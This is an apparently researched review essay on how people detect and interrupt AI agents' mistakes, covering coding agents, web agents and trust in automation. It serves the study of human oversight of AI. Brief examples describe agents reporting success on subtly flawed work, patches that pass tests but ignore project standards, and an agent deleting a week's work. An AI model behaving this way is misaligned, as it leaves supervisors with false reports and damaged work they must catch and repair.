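Compared with a strategy that knew in advance how every question would go, 73% of the mutings came too late and 18% too early. Some lateness was unavoidable, since teams usually have no reason to mute an agent until they have seen it make mistakes. The early mutings were further off, coming almost 10 questions too soon in a round of 20. Still, eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively.

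These experts were more often slow to silence a poor agent than quick to silence a good one, though the strong team shows that skilled people can also be too quick. The tournaments had no novice teams, so they can't show whether novices or experts stop good agents more often. In the tunnels, one experienced participant admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself if the participant had been more patient.

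### Acting on what anyone can see

In studies of advice, novices defer to the machine, but they were the first to step in with the robots in the tunnels. One explanation for both results is that novices rely on signs of trouble that anyone can see. They act when a robot has stopped in front of a wall because it looks broken, but a wrong diagnosis or forecast may look just like a right one and give them no reason to object.

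With a coding agent, the visible signs of trouble would be error messages, long silences and repeated commands. Correct work often includes some of these, and some defects produce none, so a supervisor who relies on them will stop some agents that are doing fine and miss some that are failing.

| | Turns | Stopped by novice | Stopped by expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating, with a visible sign | 4 | 4 | 4 |
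| Deviating, with no visible sign | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct, with a visible stall | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct, with no stall | 72 | 0 | 0 |

The novice catches 40% of the deviations and stops 20% of the correct turns, for a sensitivity of about 0.6. The expert catches 70% and stops 2%, for a sensitivity of about 2.5. If the novice learned to wait during stalls, they would raise fewer false alarms but still miss all six silent defects.

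Observations support several parts of this explanation. When asked why they intervened, novices in the tunnels cited a stopped robot, a wall or a return to ground already covered, while an experienced participant cited inefficient navigation. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people correcting a robot seem to respond more to how it moves than to how far it is from its goal, though this finding applies to people in general. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed fewer silent defects than more skilled programmers.

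Jiang and colleagues infer that visible signs caused the novices' early interventions. They quote a handful of remarks but don't count how often each group mentioned each sign. They also argue that novices' timings varied less, as they would if all the novices were reacting to the same obvious event. But this argument is weak, because they report that a standard test found no significant difference in variance between the groups. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Novices seemed especially keen on this, but the difference by expertise was also not significant.

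It is also an inference that the same novices make both mistakes, because the people who stopped early were watching a robot and the people who missed defects were checking code. The run in which the robot chose the wrong tunnel comes closest to showing both mistakes together. The wrong turn was a kind of silent defect, because the robot kept moving and nothing looked broken. Most participants failed to correct it, and the help they gave instead made the robot perform worse than if they had done nothing. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the few who noticed the wrong turn were experienced, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

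## What knowing the codebase adds

Some signs of trouble are visible only to people who know the project. Any good programmer can tell whether a new function works, but only someone who knows the codebase can tell whether the project already has one like it, or why an odd-looking line has to stay. This knowledge should help people stop an agent early when it goes wrong, but it can also lead them to stop one that has found a better way of doing something.

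### A function that already exists

Suppose an online shop has a function, `format_price`, that turns a stored amount of 1250 cents into "$12.50". A developer asks an agent to show refunds on the customer's account page. The agent reads the page (step 1), reads the refund records (step 2), writes a function called `cents_to_dollars` in a new file (step 3), uses it on the page (step 4), writes and runs a test (step 5) and reports success (step 6). The page shows the right amount and every test passes.

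A programmer with twenty years' experience who joined last week reads the new function and finds nothing wrong with it, but a maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, stops the agent at step 3, as soon as she sees the new file's name. She remembers that the project already has `format_price`, which treats yen differently because yen have no cents. The agent's version would show a refund of 1,250 yen as "$12.50". Even if it handled yen correctly, the team would have to make every later change to the price format in both places, and someone would eventually forget one.

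The duplicate is a silent defect, and general programming skill isn't enough to notice it. The newcomer could find `format_price` in a minute by searching the project for "price", but he would first have to suspect that it exists, and by then a typical turn would be over. Many participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also struggled to think of what to check. The maintainer doesn't need to check because she already knows that `format_price` exists. Codebase familiarity could therefore lead people to interrupt much earlier, even where a skilled newcomer would eventually find the same mistake.

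*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 102 Reddit discussions about supervising coding agents, in which one developer recommended checking for duplicate code whenever an agent finishes. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) demonstrates an experimental coding agent with a rule to reuse existing validation helpers and avoid creating new files unless clearly necessary. This rule gives the agent some of the maintainer's knowledge, but not where the helpers are.

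Maintainers don't know everything about their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers on projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. One developer asked an AI tool how the project tested a certain kind of change, and the tool found a helper function that the developer "didn't even know existed", which prevented a duplicate. In a project of that size, people are familiar with some parts and not others, so a study should measure how well a supervisor knows the part the agent is changing.

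### When familiarity misleads

Suppose the same maintainer wrote the shop's date-handling code years ago because the language's standard library could not deal with time zones. The library has since improved, and the agent uses it for a new delivery calendar. She sees the library's name, remembers the trouble it once caused, and stops the agent, even though its work is sound. The newcomer has no such memory and lets the agent finish.

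Whether she raised a false alarm depends on what she wanted. If the team wants all its date handling in one place until it can replace the old code everywhere, the agent went against that wish and stopping it was a hit. If she stopped it only because she believed the library still mishandled time zones, it was a false alarm. To find out which, an experimenter could tell her about the improved library afterwards and ask whether she would still object.

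The agent may not correct a maintainer who wrongly objects to a change. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on open issues in projects they had contributed to. One complained that if he called a change wrong, the agent simply reverted it. An agent that reverts changes so readily makes a mistaken objection look justified. Another developer asked the agent questions instead, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, and learned about unnecessary checks in the existing code. A maintainer who is unsure about an unfamiliar approach could ask such questions before stopping the agent.

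*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence of how strict maintainers are. Four maintainers from three well-known Python projects reviewed patches, or proposed changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. After an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, about half of the AI patches that had passed automated tests were not good enough to go into the project. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

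To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each approval rate by 68%, so an AI model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

If all the accepted human patches were sound, the maintainers had a high false-alarm rate of 32%. But some of their objections may have been reasonable, because the patches were old and a project's standards can change. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. They judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections must have been to details rather than the whole approach. The review provides no hit rate, because the maintainers' own verdicts determined which AI patches counted as faulty.

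The maintainers' review also can't show how much of what they noticed came from knowing the project, because no equally skilled outsiders reviewed the same patches. METR's staff had reviewed some AI patches in an earlier study, but the human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the maintainers' review, and METR warns against comparing the two sets of results. The AI patches that the maintainers reviewed came from models released up to late 2025, so the share of bad ones may be lower today.

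### Maintainers using AI in their own projects

Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

That slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before mid-2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both 95% confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks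 they didn't want to do without AI.

The original trial is still useful evidence of how maintainers judge AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line, and all of them said they had to modify the code. Several complained that the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", which was hard to convey to the model. Another said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. A skilled newcomer would easily overlook these mistakes. But the developers rejected changes after the AI had proposed them, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often they interrupted it.

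AI slowed these developers more on tasks that they knew well. Becker and colleagues had asked the developers whether they had done that type of task before, which is closer to task expertise than to codebase familiarity. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) estimated that AI had saved three hours. All 16 developers knew their projects, so the trial did not test what happens when people supervise an AI in a codebase they don't know.

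Kumar and colleagues came closer to the comparison we need because they measured familiarity and recorded when developers stopped the agent. Developers who had made more than ten commits (saved sets of changes) to the project in the previous four months gave the agent expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code changes, compared with 48% for the others. Expert knowledge means information the agent could not have learned from the issue description or error messages, such as the project's custom of not setting an upper limit on a version number.

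The developers stopped the agent early in 11% of their 269 prompts, but Kumar and colleagues don't give separate figures for those who knew the project better. Such figures probably wouldn't show whether familiarity matters, because there were only about 30 stops. If the two groups had sent equal numbers of prompts, one would have had to stop the agent about twice as often as the other for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Even that estimate treats the prompts as independent, although they came from just 19 people.

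As with task expertise, it isn't obvious which group should interrupt more, because knowing the project could help developers both prevent mistakes and notice the ones that remain. The timing of their advice suggests that they can't prevent every mistake in advance. Across all developers, 49% of requests for a new change included expert knowledge, compared with 65% of requests to improve a change the agent had made. Developers may remember many of a project's unwritten rules only when they see the agent break them. If so, codebase familiarity prevents fewer interruptions than task expertise does, and is more useful for noticing what has gone wrong.

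### Noticing a problem and letting the agent continue

One of these developers noticed a problem early but didn't interrupt. The agent had started some tests, and they were taking a long time. He knew from experience with the project that they must be failing, whereas an outsider would have known only that they were slow. Rather than stop the agent and explain, he worked on the problem by hand while it discovered the failure itself.

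A colleague in the same study watched the agent doing something that was "no longer helpful" but let it finish, fearing that an interruption would break something. In signal detection terms, both developers could tell the work was going badly but had a high criterion for interrupting. Familiarity may therefore help people recognize a deviation without making them much quicker to stop it. These are only two cases, and most of the 19 developers had never used this agent before.

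Many experienced developers don't watch agents closely enough for their knowledge to help during a run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, held in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and mostly gave them small tasks and checked the results afterwards. When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often because the agent had been running for an unusually long time, which anyone could notice without knowing the codebase. Two developers found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

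The discussions that Park and colleagues collected in the summer of 2026 contain a similar imbalance. Of 1,114 relevant excerpts, 366 concerned the review of finished work and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts show what people write about, not how they spend their time. Park and colleagues also observed 19 developers at work on their own projects. Some watched the agent continuously, while others turned to different work or to YouTube and came back later. One described reading for a while, leaving, and stopping the agent if something seemed "really off" on the next look. A maintainer who works this way may recognize the duplicated function as soon as they see it, but not see it until five minutes after the agent wrote it.

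Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they checked agents' work more strictly in large existing codebases than in new prototypes. One approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to explain exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. But a mistake in an established product usually does more damage than one in a prototype, so the developers may have been responding to this greater risk rather than to how well they knew the code.

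They also described trusting the agent in areas they knew little about. One had to rely on the model when it used a library he had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing all the lines and finding that they "looked legit". Both lacked task expertise rather than familiarity with the codebase, so the interviews are better evidence that people defer to the agent when they don't know a subject than that they defer when they don't know a particular codebase.

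These studies make it likely that developers who know a codebase recognize some problems that tests and skilled newcomers miss. But none of the studies reports interruptions separately for people who know the codebase and people who don't, so they do not show that familiar developers interrupt sooner or that their interruptions are more often right.

An experiment could separate familiarity from skill by having the maintainers of two projects supervise the same agent in both. Each maintainer would be an insider in one project and a skilled newcomer in the other, so differences in general ability would largely cancel out. The agent's work would include sound approaches that the project had never used and functions that duplicated existing ones. If familiarity helps in the way the first example suggests, maintainers should stop the duplicates several steps earlier in their own project. If it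 also misleads them, they should stop more of the sound approaches there too.

### How delegation could erode familiarity

Developers learn a codebase largely by writing it, and they write less of it when they use agents. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 listed losing their understanding of the codebase among their main concerns. Only subtle bugs that pass review worried more of them (13). The two concerns are connected, because a developer who has lost track of the code is less likely to notice a subtle bug in it.

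A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a maintainer understands 90% of her project, and 5% of the code, chosen at random, is new each month. As long as she writes the new code herself and understands 90% of it, her overall understanding stays the same. Now suppose that an agent writes all the new code and she understands only 30% of it after a quick review. Even if she forgets nothing, her understanding falls to

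30% + 60% × 0.95¹² ≈ 62%

after a year, and to about 48% after two. If she can catch a duplicate only when she knows the original function, she will catch 62% of duplicates after a year instead of 90%. Her interruptions for this reason will fall by almost a third although the agent is making just as many mistakes. A usage log would show the same fall if the agent had improved.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level", and that even a small task, such as changing a font size, had taken him quite a while. But developers can take steps to understand more of the code. In the discussions that Park and colleagues studied, one developer read the agent's code after each run to keep a mental model of the system. Another periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

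Agents can also teach people about a codebase. In the sessions that Kumar and colleagues observed, people asked for an explanation of existing code in 27% of their prompts. Maintainers of large projects have also always had to supervise code that other people wrote. Delegation is most likely to do harm when it replaces both writing and reading code.

Tools that adapt to their users could make the problem worse. Hedwig, the agent built by Shukla and colleagues, asks for approval less often in parts of a project where the developer has approved similar changes before. A developer who approves changes because she no longer follows the code could get fewer questions about the parts she understands least. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might limit this effect, but the published test used simulated approval histories rather than real developers.

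None of these studies measured erosion over time. The survey recorded a worry, the interviews recorded impressions, and the experiment in which students with less knowledge understood less of their agent-written code covered only one task. To measure erosion, researchers would need to test developers on their own projects before and after several months of delegation, planting duplicated functions both times, and compare them with developers who kept writing code by hand. That comparison group might be hard to find. METR struggled to recruit and keep developers for its follow-up trial, partly because many no longer wanted to do even half of their work without AI.

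## Differences between people supervising web agents

Web agents click and type in a browser on a user's behalf. Experts and novices differ less here than in programming, because most everyday web tasks take no special training and few users know an airline's booking site as well as a maintainer knows her codebase. However, users know their own preferences better than anyone else does. Several research teams have recorded when people step in on web agents, but they have seldom checked who was right to step in, and almost never whether knowing the task made a difference.

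### What expertise means on the web

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) show that a task includes things the agent must leave alone. In their example, a user asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by one day. The agent must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a settled flight booking as it is. Someone who has used the calendar site for years might notice that the agent is about to move every weekly briefing instead of one, and an office administrator might remember that the meeting room needs rebooking. Only the traveler knows that the flight is settled, so she can stop the agent as soon as it opens the airline's page, even if she has never seen that page before.

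People don't always apply this knowledge in time. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found that users often left preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, out of their instructions and noticed only when they saw what the agent was doing. Some never noticed, because they looked only at the agent's choice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked people to supervise a shopping agent. One participant accepted the trash bags it picked, then went back to the website and realized they were probably a smaller size. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

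A web user may be the best judge of a choice and still let a bad one through. For example, a shopper who watches the agent open one product page can't see a better product that it skipped. Developers have a similar problem when they remember a project's unwritten rules only after the agent breaks one, but they can at least see the code that the agent changed.

### Four hundred recorded runs

Guo and colleagues recruited 20 people, aged 20 to 30, to work with a web agent in their own browsers. Each person completed ten assigned tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten they chose themselves. These 400 runs make up the CowCorpus dataset. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any point.

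Users stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences, and to help with things the agent couldn't handle, such as dropdown menus and captchas. A user who takes over to solve a captcha has not found fault with the agent's work.

Guo and colleagues summarize each person's behavior with four measures. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon with free cancellation. The agent opens a booking site (step 1), enters the city (step 2) and opens the calendar (step 3), but can't operate it. The user picks the two dates (steps 4 and 5). The agent then searches (step 6), sorts by price (step 7), opens a hotel's page (step 8) and selects a nonrefundable room (step 9). The user switches to a refundable one (step 10), which completes the task.

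| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all steps | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average place of the human steps, where 1 is the end of the run | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1 / 2 = 50% |

None of these measures records whether an intervention was justified. Position is also a poor measure of how promptly someone reacts. The user in the example corrected the room one step after the agent chose it, as quickly as anyone could, but the correction counts as very late because the mistake came near the end. The correction also lowers the handback rate, although there was nothing left to hand back. A user who pauses the agent, looks at the page and lets it continue has taken no steps, so these formulas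 don't count the pause as an intervention.

The recording method may make people look better at anticipating mistakes than they were. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. Guo and colleagues note that some users who had to repeat a task stopped the agent preemptively. The submitted run doesn't show that these users had just watched the agent make the same mistake in an earlier attempt.

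### Why people stepped in less on their own tasks

The intensity of human involvement was 21.63% on the set tasks and 16.06% on the tasks people chose themselves. Nobody recorded whether participants had used the websites before, and the two kinds of task differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't establish that people interrupt less when they know the task.

The tasks participants chose were shorter, averaging 7.0 steps compared with 8.7, and 58% of them were searches for information. Participants could pick tasks they expected the agent to complete and describe them in their own words. They could also object because of personal preferences. A participant with no wish to visit Miami will probably accept any round trip under $2,000, but might reject a flight for her own vacation because it leaves at six in the morning. If such preferences made people quicker to step in, the figures would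 understate how much easier the chosen tasks were for the agent.

A better-controlled comparison would assign each participant's chosen tasks to a second participant, with the same wording, website and agent, so that any difference between the two would come from the people. If some of the second participants used the website every day and others had never visited it, the experiment could also separate the effect of knowing the site from the effect of knowing what the first person wanted.

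The published counts of human steps don't agree with each other. Guo and colleagues give a total of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps. They also report averages per task, of 1.6 human steps on set tasks and 0.9 on chosen ones. With 200 tasks of each kind, these imply

200 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.9 = 500

human steps, about a third of the stated total. The same calculation for the agent gives 2,640 steps, close to the published figure, so the problem seems to lie in the human count. If people had really taken 1,476 steps, the overall intensity would be 54%, far above the figure for either kind of task. The lower count is therefore more plausible. Perhaps the higher one includes small actions, such as individual clicks, that the averages combine.

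The definition of intensity is also inconsistent, though this is a smaller problem. The formula divides human steps by agent steps, but the published percentages are labelled as people's share of all actions. The percentages are closer to the values the formula gives.

### Four groups from twenty people

Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort participants into groups.

| Group | How often they step in | When | What they do next |
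|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes return control |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually return control |

The descriptions are believable, and developers also differ in how much autonomy they grant coding agents. But k-means clustering would have produced four groups from almost any data, because the researcher chooses the number of groups beforehand. The method starts with four centers, assigns each person to the nearest, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. Guo and colleagues call the groups stable, but they report no test of whether the same groups would appear if a few of the participants or tasks were different.

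The 20 participants average five per group, and the measures for each person are noisy. If participants took 500 steps in all, the average person took 25. At two steps per intervention, that is about 12 interventions in 20 runs. Someone who returns control half the time could easily do so after 3 to 9 of those 12, a handback rate of 25% to 75%. The same person could therefore be placed in either the takeover group or the collaborative group by chance.

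In a later analysis, Guo and colleagues report 131 steps for the takeover group, including 11 interventions. An average participant's 20 runs contain about 157 steps, so either the group had very few members or the analysis used only part of their data.

Guo and colleagues first say that people in the hands-off group rarely intervened and later that they never did. If they never did, their position and handback rate are both zero divided by zero. The analysis must then have filled in some value for them, and that value would have helped determine which group they were assigned to.

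CowCorpus already contains the data to test whether people stay in the same group when their tasks change. Researchers could group people by how they behaved on their ten set tasks, group them again by how they behaved on their ten chosen tasks, and count how many changed groups. Some changes would be normal, since users in SWE-chat also behaved differently from one session to another.

Guo and colleagues did not test whether expertise predicts a person's group or any of the four measures, although their appendix lists some relevant background. Eighteen of the 20 participants used AI a few times a day. Nineteen rated their familiarity with AI agents from 1 to 7, and their answers covered the whole scale, with a median of 5. Someone with each participant's four measures could correlate them with these ratings, but with 19 people, only a correlation of about 0.46 or more would be statistically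 significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The appendix also doesn't report how well participants knew the websites or the subjects of the tasks.

### Predicting the next intervention

If people have consistent styles, it should be possible to predict when they will intervene. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene at each step, given the run so far, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. The test set had 251 steps, and the published rates imply that users intervened at 37 of them.

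The best model by most measures, a version of Google's Gemma trained on CowCorpus, was 85.3% accurate at predicting whether users would intervene at each step. Always predicting "no intervention" would be equally accurate, because users let the agent continue at 214 of the 251 steps. The model predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 happened, so its eight false alarms cancelled out the eight interventions it predicted correctly.

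The F1 score is more informative for rare events because it ignores the steps where a model correctly predicts nothing. It combines precision, the share of predicted interventions that happened, with recall, the share of actual interventions that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the trained model, precision is 8/16 and recall is 8/37, so F1 is 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1.

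| Predictor | Interventions predicted | Of these, correct | Step accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict one | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict one | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Trained Gemma model | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

An F1 of 0.302 is a small improvement on the 0.257 from predicting an intervention at every step, which takes no skill. One untrained setup, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a slightly higher F1, but it raised 74 false alarms while correctly predicting 21 interventions. Guo and colleagues emphasize that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the gain is that large only because the untrained Gemma model predicted interventions almost everywhere and was right just 24% of the time. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

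Individual style may still be a useful predictor despite these scores. The general model's input covered only the current run, so it included little information about the person. Step accuracy would also hide the value of knowing someone's style. If one user intervenes at 30% of steps and another at 5%, the best guess at any single step is "no intervention" for both, so knowing their styles doesn't improve accuracy. It would still help predict how often each user intervenes over a hundred steps.

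Guo and colleagues trained separate models for three of the groups, leaving out the hands-off users. On a score that rewards good timing, each model generally did best on its own group, except that the hands-on model worked better for the takeover group. This is weak evidence that style predicts when people intervene, because the groups were based on when the same people had intervened, apparently including in the test runs. A fair test would assign new users to groups using a few early runs or a questionnaire, then predict when they intervene in later runs.

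Even a perfect model of this kind would predict when users intervene, not when they should, so it would copy their misses and false alarms along with their good decisions. When Guo and colleagues built the predictions into a web agent, so that it asked for help only when it predicted an intervention, 16 users gave it satisfaction ratings 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had given the original. But if the agent's predictions were like those of the general models, it would not have asked for help nearly four in five times when a user would have stepped in.

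### How often people catch a web agent's mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute*, the experiment in which users' edits spoiled an agent's correct plans, is a better source on accuracy. About half of the participants could also approve, correct or replace each action while the agent carried out a plan. Of these 124 people, 114 changed at least one action.

In one task, the agent had to plan a trip to Japan that included the Nara deer park on October 4. Its plan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It got the right result 6% of the time without human help and 23% of the time when people could check each action, so people rescued roughly one in five of the runs that would have failed. They could catch the mistake by comparing the itinerary with the written request, without knowing anything about Japan or travel websites. They might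 have been more likely to notice a wrong date if the trip had been their own vacation.

Success also fell on two tasks when users could step in during execution, from 95% to 89% on the alarm task and from 98% to 91% on a flight booking. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both are consistent with needless interventions lowering success.

*Plan-Then-Execute* is also one of the few experiments to compare people by their background. Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's final result was correct (r = −0.195), as were those with a greater general tendency to trust automation (r = −0.174). Both correlations are small, and the larger accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. None of the background measures predicted how often the task succeeded.

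Experienced users reported more trust in the agent on the questionnaire, so one explanation is that this trust led them to accept more wrong results. That would be a difference in criterion rather than sensitivity, but the measure counts all correct judgments together, so it can't separate the two. The experiment also didn't measure task expertise, since "familiarity" in the questionnaire meant familiarity with such systems, not with booking flights or paying credit card bills. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment, so its mistakes may have been cruder than those of current agents.

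An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how a supervisor can avoid harm without recognizing it. They built websites with 16 "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. The 22 participants did half the tasks alone and in the other half watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator, which they could pause or reject. People often stopped the agent at the first thing they didn't expect, such as its failure to scroll through the terms and conditions.

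This wary approach worked quite well for the ticked box, which participants avoided 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising. Tang and colleagues say that supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. Yet participants noticed fewer of the manipulations when supervising than when working alone. Operator also paused to ask for confirmation on some tasks, so part of the improvement came from the agent's design. Because every task contained a manipulation, the experiment can't measure how often this approach causes false alarms.

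Differences between interfaces may matter as much as differences between people. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting those that occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for a decision. A knowledgeable user may therefore miss a mistake that a clearer display would have shown to anyone.

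### Studies in which expertise barely varies

Other recent studies of web and computer-use agents provide little evidence about expertise because their participants or tasks were too alike. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) used tasks that ordinary people already knew, so that unfamiliarity would not explain the failures. This suits a study of usability, but it rules out comparing people who know a task with people who don't.

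In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), all 20 participants were computer science students who had used ChatGPT but had little experience of delegating to agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited only employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Comparing the two studies would not help show how experience affects supervision, because the students decided how much to delegate, while the employees checked finished runs.

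Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *‘Here, Let Me Help’*, observed 30 people, mostly new to web agents, as they worked through 12 tasks on live websites. Besides stopping or overriding the agent, participants sometimes guided it or prepared the page for it without stopping it. A log of stops would omit this help, much as a chat log omits the corrections developers make by hand. If skilled users help this way more often, counting stops would make them look more passive than they are.

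According to *Here, Let Me Help*, CHI 2026 map's online review of the study, the researchers suggest that more experienced users may intervene earlier and tolerate delays less. The study's 30 participants were too similar to show whether this is so. In the robot experiment in the tunnels, by contrast, novices stepped in first.

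## Whether attitudes toward automation predict interruptions

Two people who know a task equally well may still supervise an agent differently if one trusts machines and the other doesn't. Psychologists have measured such attitudes since the early 1990s, mostly in people who use alarms, autopilots and other automated aids. Their questionnaires partly predict how much people will say they trust a system, but only weakly predict how people use it. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the questionnaires predict how often people interrupt an AI agent.

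### Four attitudes

In 2008, Merritt and Ilgen distinguished a person's stable tendency to trust machines from their trust in a particular machine. A 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, summarized in Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), divided trust further, into three kinds. Dispositional trust is the enduring tendency, and varies with age and culture. Situational trust depends on the job, its risks and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. A developer might generally distrust machines but trust a coding agent to write tests, then lose that trust after it deletes a week's work.

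Complacency is a failure to check automation often enough. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire to measure how prone people are to it. They asked, for example, whether automatic landing systems had made flying safer, and whether people would rather deposit money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. These questions measure confidence in machines more than willingness to leave them unwatched, so newer questionnaires include direct questions about monitoring. The distinction matters for agents because a busy developer might hand over every tedious job and still check each one.

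The last attitude is the *perfect automation schema*, the belief that automation is either flawless or useless. People who hold this belief expect a lot from a machine and dismiss it after one error.

| Attitude | A typical statement, in paraphrase | Possible effect on interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| General propensity to trust machines | I trust a machine until it gives me a reason not to | Fewer, from the first session |
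| Trust in one system | This system is dependable | Fewer as the agent proves itself |
| Proneness to complacency | Constantly checking on automation wastes time | Fewer and later, especially when busy |
| Belief that automation is flawless or useless | A system that makes an error is broken | Few before the first visible error, many after it |

### What trust questionnaires predict in the laboratory

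Patton collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Patton gives 0.13 in another passage, and weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives a similar average of about 0.16. If trust and use both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 means the more trusting of two people will also use the automation more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

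The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the same six people produced both the 0.71 and a −0.16. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Most of this research concerned trust in one system. A general attitude to machines is further removed from what someone does with a particular tool, so we expect it to predict even less.

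The link is weak partly because people compare the machine with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, which included simulating a warehouse and spotting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. A senior engineer may trust an agent more than a junior colleague does and still stop it sooner, because she trusts her own judgment even more. People also have practical reasons to rely on a system, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025).

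In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Aviators with a greater general propensity to trust technology reported more trust in this system (p = 0.047). But neither general trust nor trust in this system predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts to use it.

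The task mattered more. The aviators switched automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases when managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 when monitoring the system's gauges and signals. They also accepted more prompts when their workload was high. But with 17 people, only a correlation of about 0.48 or more would be statistically significant. An experiment would need about 350 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, so the aviators' results are compatible with the small effect in Patton's review.

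In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) measured 28 characteristics of 52 students, including personality, appetite for risk and the belief that automation is flawless or useless. The students steered a drifting circle with a joystick while an imperfect alarm signalled whether there was a person in a set of photographs. They had to leave the steering task to check the photographs themselves. Continuing to steer whenever the alarm was silent is much like trusting an agent because it has reported no problem.

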